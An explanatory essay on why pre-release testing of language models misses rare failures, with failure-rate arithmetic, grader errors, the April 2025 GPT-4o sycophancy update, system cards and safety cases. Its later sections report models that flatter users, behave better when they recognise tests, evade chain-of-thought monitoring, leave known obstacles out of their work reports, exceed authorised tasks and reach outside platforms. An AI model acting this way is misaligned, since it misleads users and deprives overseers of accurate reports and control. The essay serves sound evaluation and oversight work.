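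Language models are much harder to test because users can type anything. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{80}$ possible sequences of 20 words. Most are nonsense, but no test set can cover more than a tiny part of the rest. In a long conversation, the model's own replies become part of the input. The model also draws its words at random. If it answers a certain prompt badly one time in 100, a test that tries the prompt once will miss the problem 99% of the time.

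Marking the answers is difficult too. Five good letters of complaint may have hardly a sentence in common, so a program can't mark them by matching them to a reference answer. Many benchmarks avoid this by asking only questions with a checkable answer, but then the score may be misleading. Lee and colleagues say a benchmark lacks internal validity when a model can reach the right answers through a shortcut, construct validity when it doesn't measure what people believe it measures, and external validity when it has no clear connection to a real task. For example, a model might do well on medical exam questions, which list every relevant symptom, but badly with a patient who leaves out the important one.

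In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that companies and governments still base release decisions partly on benchmark scores. They add that benchmarks vary greatly in quality, and that many stop distinguishing between models once most models score near the maximum.

### How many clean trials a rare failure needs

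Even a test that measures exactly the right thing can miss a rare failure. Suppose a developer runs $n$ independent trials and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the true rate were above the bound, the developer would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the test can't show that. The last column of the table gives the maximum number of failures per day that the bound allows in a service handling a billion messages a day.

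| Clean trials | 95% upper bound | Failures per day at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 per 1,000 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 3 per 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 30 million | 1 per 10 million | 100 |
| 3 billion | 1 per billion | 1 |

The figure of a billion messages a day is made up but plausible. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million in the spring of 2025, and two messages a day from each would make a billion. At that volume, the smallest failure rate that OpenAI's deployment simulations could detect, about 1 in 200,000, would mean 5,000 failures a day.

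One failure in the sample raises the bound from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$. Small counts also make it hard to tell whether a new model is worse than the old one. Suppose the old model averages two failures per 200,000 replies, and the new one fails four times in a test of that size. The rate may have doubled, but the old model would also produce four or more failures in about 14% of such tests.

The trials must also be independent. A developer might draw 100 replies to each of 1,000 prompts and count them as 100,000 trials. If each prompt either always causes the failure or never does, the extra replies add no information, and the bound is 3 per 1,000 instead of 3 per 100,000.

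### Graders that make more errors than the model

The calculations so far assume a grader that catches every failure and raises no false alarms. Suppose instead that the grader wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 acceptable replies, and that the true failure rate is 1 in 10 million. In 30 million replies, there would be about three real failures and about 30,000 false flags. At two minutes per flag, people would need about 1,000 hours to find the three failures.

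In general, with a true rate $q$, a grader that catches a share $s$ of the failures and a false-positive rate $f$, the share of replies flagged is

$$s\,q + f\,(1-q).$$

When the rate of unacceptable replies, $q$, is much smaller than the grader's false-positive rate, $f$, almost all flags are false positives. Subtracting $f$ doesn't solve the problem, because the developer has only an estimate of it. If the grader flags 100 of 100,000 replies that people have confirmed to be acceptable, the statistical uncertainty in $f$ is about 1 in 10,000, which is 1,000 times the rate the developer wants to measure. For half the flags to be genuine, the false-positive rate would have to be as low as about 1 in 10 million, and showing that a grader is that accurate would take tens of millions of confirmed replies.

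Using two graders can reduce false flags. If each wrongly flags 1 acceptable reply in 1,000 and their mistakes are independent, they will both flag only 1 acceptable reply in a million. In practice, both may misread the same joke or passage of fiction, and then the second grader helps much less.

Missed failures weaken the bound as well. If a grader catches 80% of failures and flags none of the $n$ replies, the bound rises from $3/n$ to $3.75/n$. This correction assumes the grader misses failures at random. If it never detects a certain kind of failure, the test provides no bound on that kind, however many replies it grades.

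Comparing two models is somewhat easier, since the same grader makes similar mistakes on both. But false flags still hide real changes. If the true failure rate doubles from 1 to 2 per 100,000, and the grader adds 10 false flags per 100,000 for each model, the measured rate rises only from 11 to 12.

### When the traffic changes

A correct bound on the failure rate can also become useless after release if the model starts receiving a different mix of messages. Suppose 1 message in 100,000 asks about the dose of a medicine for a child, and the model gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 10 of these questions. The overall failure rate is then 1 in a million, and a test on 100,000 random messages will find no failures about 90% of the time. The developer will then correctly conclude that the rate is below 3 per 100,000. But if an app for parents adopts the same model, and 1 in 100 of its messages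 asks about children's doses, the failure rate in the app will be 1 in 1,000, about 33 times the bound.

A developer who had thought to test questions about doses could have found the problem with 300 of them, which should produce about 30 dangerous answers. This is the best argument for hand-made tests and red-teaming, which look for failures where they are likely rather than in a random sample. But the results don't give an overall failure rate until someone estimates how often those questions occur.

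Bengio and colleagues also warn that finding no risk doesn't mean the risk is low. Earlier research shows that red teams often miss bugs, especially when they have limited access or resources. Their findings also depend on their members, their instructions, the number of attack rounds they try and the tools the model can use. So when a red team finds no failures, the result is harder to interpret than a random sample with no failures, which at least bounds the failure rate for the traffic it came from.

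### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known testing failure involved a common problem. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model much more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

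The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The model generally did well on offline evaluations, including those of its behaviour. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, and the small share of users who received the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were not looking specifically for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. It released the model because of the favourable results, despite the testers' impressions.

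By Sunday 27 April, it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A bigger A/B test would probably not have helped. Users tend to like agreement, so a measure of whether they like the model will often favour a sycophantic one, and adding users would only have made the misleading result more precise. OpenAI had also trained the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it used such ratings as one of the measures in its A/B tests. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on that measure whether or not it has become more helpful.

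OpenAI concluded that it should have listened to the testers, which is reasonable for this release, but testers' impressions need the same scrutiny as any other warning sign. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have felt that something was slightly off before a release that went well. If this happens before most releases, blocking a release every time would hold back many good ones. A better response is to turn the impression into a specific test before deciding, and OpenAI did add sycophancy tests afterwards. It also promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when it had only qualitative evidence, and planned an optional early trial for some users.

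### Pre-release assessment in 2026

Since then, developers have added many tests, but they have become harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues list this problem among the main developments since their previous report, in January 2025. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and they exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers attempts to get around the model's restrictions, mental health conversations with simulated users, factual errors, a search tool that testers had deliberately broken, and a deployment simulation of internal coding work. It also includes outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Six days after publication, OpenAI expanded its account of the limitations, adding that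 the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

This assessment appears to make little use of measurements of the network's internals. No heading in the card's chapters on alignment and monitorability mentions activations or weights. The closest thing to such measurements is the long series of monitorability tests, which are useful only as long as the model's written reasoning reflects what it will do.

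Evaluation awareness is a particular problem because it reduces the evidence that clean trials provide. If a model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those, 100,000 clean trials provide only as much evidence about its behaviour with users as 10,000 would otherwise, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 3 to 30 per 100,000. If the model recognises every test, the trials give no bound.

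According to Forkast, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may mention the ones it recognises less often. Studying the network's internals could help to tell these apart. If researchers find a direction in the model's activations that represents being tested, they can weaken it and see whether misbehaviour increases. An increase would suggest that the model had been behaving better because it recognised the test, though weakening the direction might also have affected something else.

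In its summary of the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought in some tests. The blogger thezvi quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and argues that evaluations will mislead more as models improve, so a model that matches its predecessor's scores is probably less safe. This is a prediction rather than a measurement, but it follows if the newer model recognises more of the tests and behaves better in those it recognises.

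### GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers can decide against releasing a model even when their tests are imperfect. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some internal tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in those respects. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the article does not name, and calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model over safety.

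The decision shows that OpenAI would act on a bad result, unlike in April 2025, when it dismissed the testers' impressions. It doesn't show how accurate the tests are, because OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra and so nobody can compare the test results with the model's behaviour among users. If developers always hold back models that test badly, they can check their forecasts only on those that test well. They could learn more by running deployment simulations of rejected models, though those are also forecasts.

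Less than two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). In the summary thezvi quotes, OpenAI says the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This is close to one of the two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may have been much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, but outsiders can't tell without both models' scores and the threshold OpenAI applied.

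Repeated testing can also let a bad model through. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing all the tests, and a developer tests seven unsafe versions. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 52%. Developers can reduce this risk by holding back some tests until training ends. The revised GPT-6 Astra card identifies which alignment evaluations OpenAI built after training, and results on those deserve more weight.

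More models may be rejected before release. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) cites an Axios report in which OpenAI and Anthropic employees say that some unreleased models are harder to control in internal tests and may never reach the public. But keeping a model inside the company does not remove the risk. Bloomberg notes that both companies have reported incidents in which test versions of their models gained access to outside platforms. OpenAI has therefore added an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before the company's own staff use it, so some failures have to be predicted well before release.

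### What a safety case would have to add

Readers of a list of test results have to work out what the results imply. A safety case, as Bengio and colleagues define it, is a developer's step-by-step argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Researchers have begun to explore safety cases for the most capable AI systems, and some companies mention them in their safety frameworks.

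A developer making a safety case would have to state the failure, the acceptable rate and the conditions of use, then show how the evidence supports the claim. Suppose it claims that at most 1 message in 10 million will lead the service to give a user working instructions for making a dangerous poison. Testing this directly would take 30 million clean trials and an almost perfect grader. The developer could instead divide the claim into parts:

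1. At most 1 message in 20,000 asks for such instructions, according to a sample of real traffic.
2. The model complies with at most 1 such request in 100, because it refused 300 out of 300 in a test.
3. A separate filter misses at most 1 in 5 of the dangerous answers that the model does write.

Multiplying these gives

$$\frac{1}{20{,}000}\times\frac{1}{100}\times\frac{1}{5} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}.$$

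The developer now needs far fewer trials, but has to defend more assumptions. If each of the three figures is a 95% upper bound, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15%. The calculation also assumes that the filter does equally well on the requests that get past the model. A user who disguises a request well enough to fool the model may fool the filter too. If the filter missed all of those answers, the rate would be 1 in 2 million, five times the claimed limit. Bengio and colleagues recommend several layers of safeguards for this sort of risk, but specify that the layers should be independent.

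The second figure is probably the weakest, because it comes from 300 requests that testers wrote, and real users can keep trying new wordings after release. More tests would help only if they resembled what users will try. Understanding how the model refuses could provide a different kind of evidence, if researchers could show that the same mechanism handles untested wordings. That claim would have to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and current interpretability methods don't meet that standard.

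The developer also needs to specify when a safety case stops applying. The bound on requests holds only for the traffic in the sample, so the developer would have to keep measuring that traffic and name the rate at which it will restrict or withdraw the model. It would also have to repeat the relevant tests after changing the weights, the system prompt or the filter. OpenAI first corrected the GPT-4o update about three days after the rollout began. At a billion messages a day and a failure rate of 1 in 10 million, a three-day delay would allow about 300 failures.

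A staged release can reduce the number of failures that reach users while still providing evidence about the failure rate. If the developer first gives the model to 1% of users, it will collect 30 million messages in three days, which is enough for a bound of 1 in 10 million if none of them leads to a failure. At that rate, the developer should expect about three failures during the trial, compared with 300 if it had released the model to everyone for the same three days. But somebody has to notice those failures, and a grader with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would make them hard to find by raising about 30,000 false alarms. A staged release is also unsuitable for ruling out a failure that must not happen even once, because it reveals the failure only after it has happened.

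Someone still has to decide whether 1 in 10 million is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues report that there is no established way to validate developers' decisions about acceptable risk before release. An outside reviewer could check every step of the calculation above and still object to allowing 100 sets of working instructions a day.
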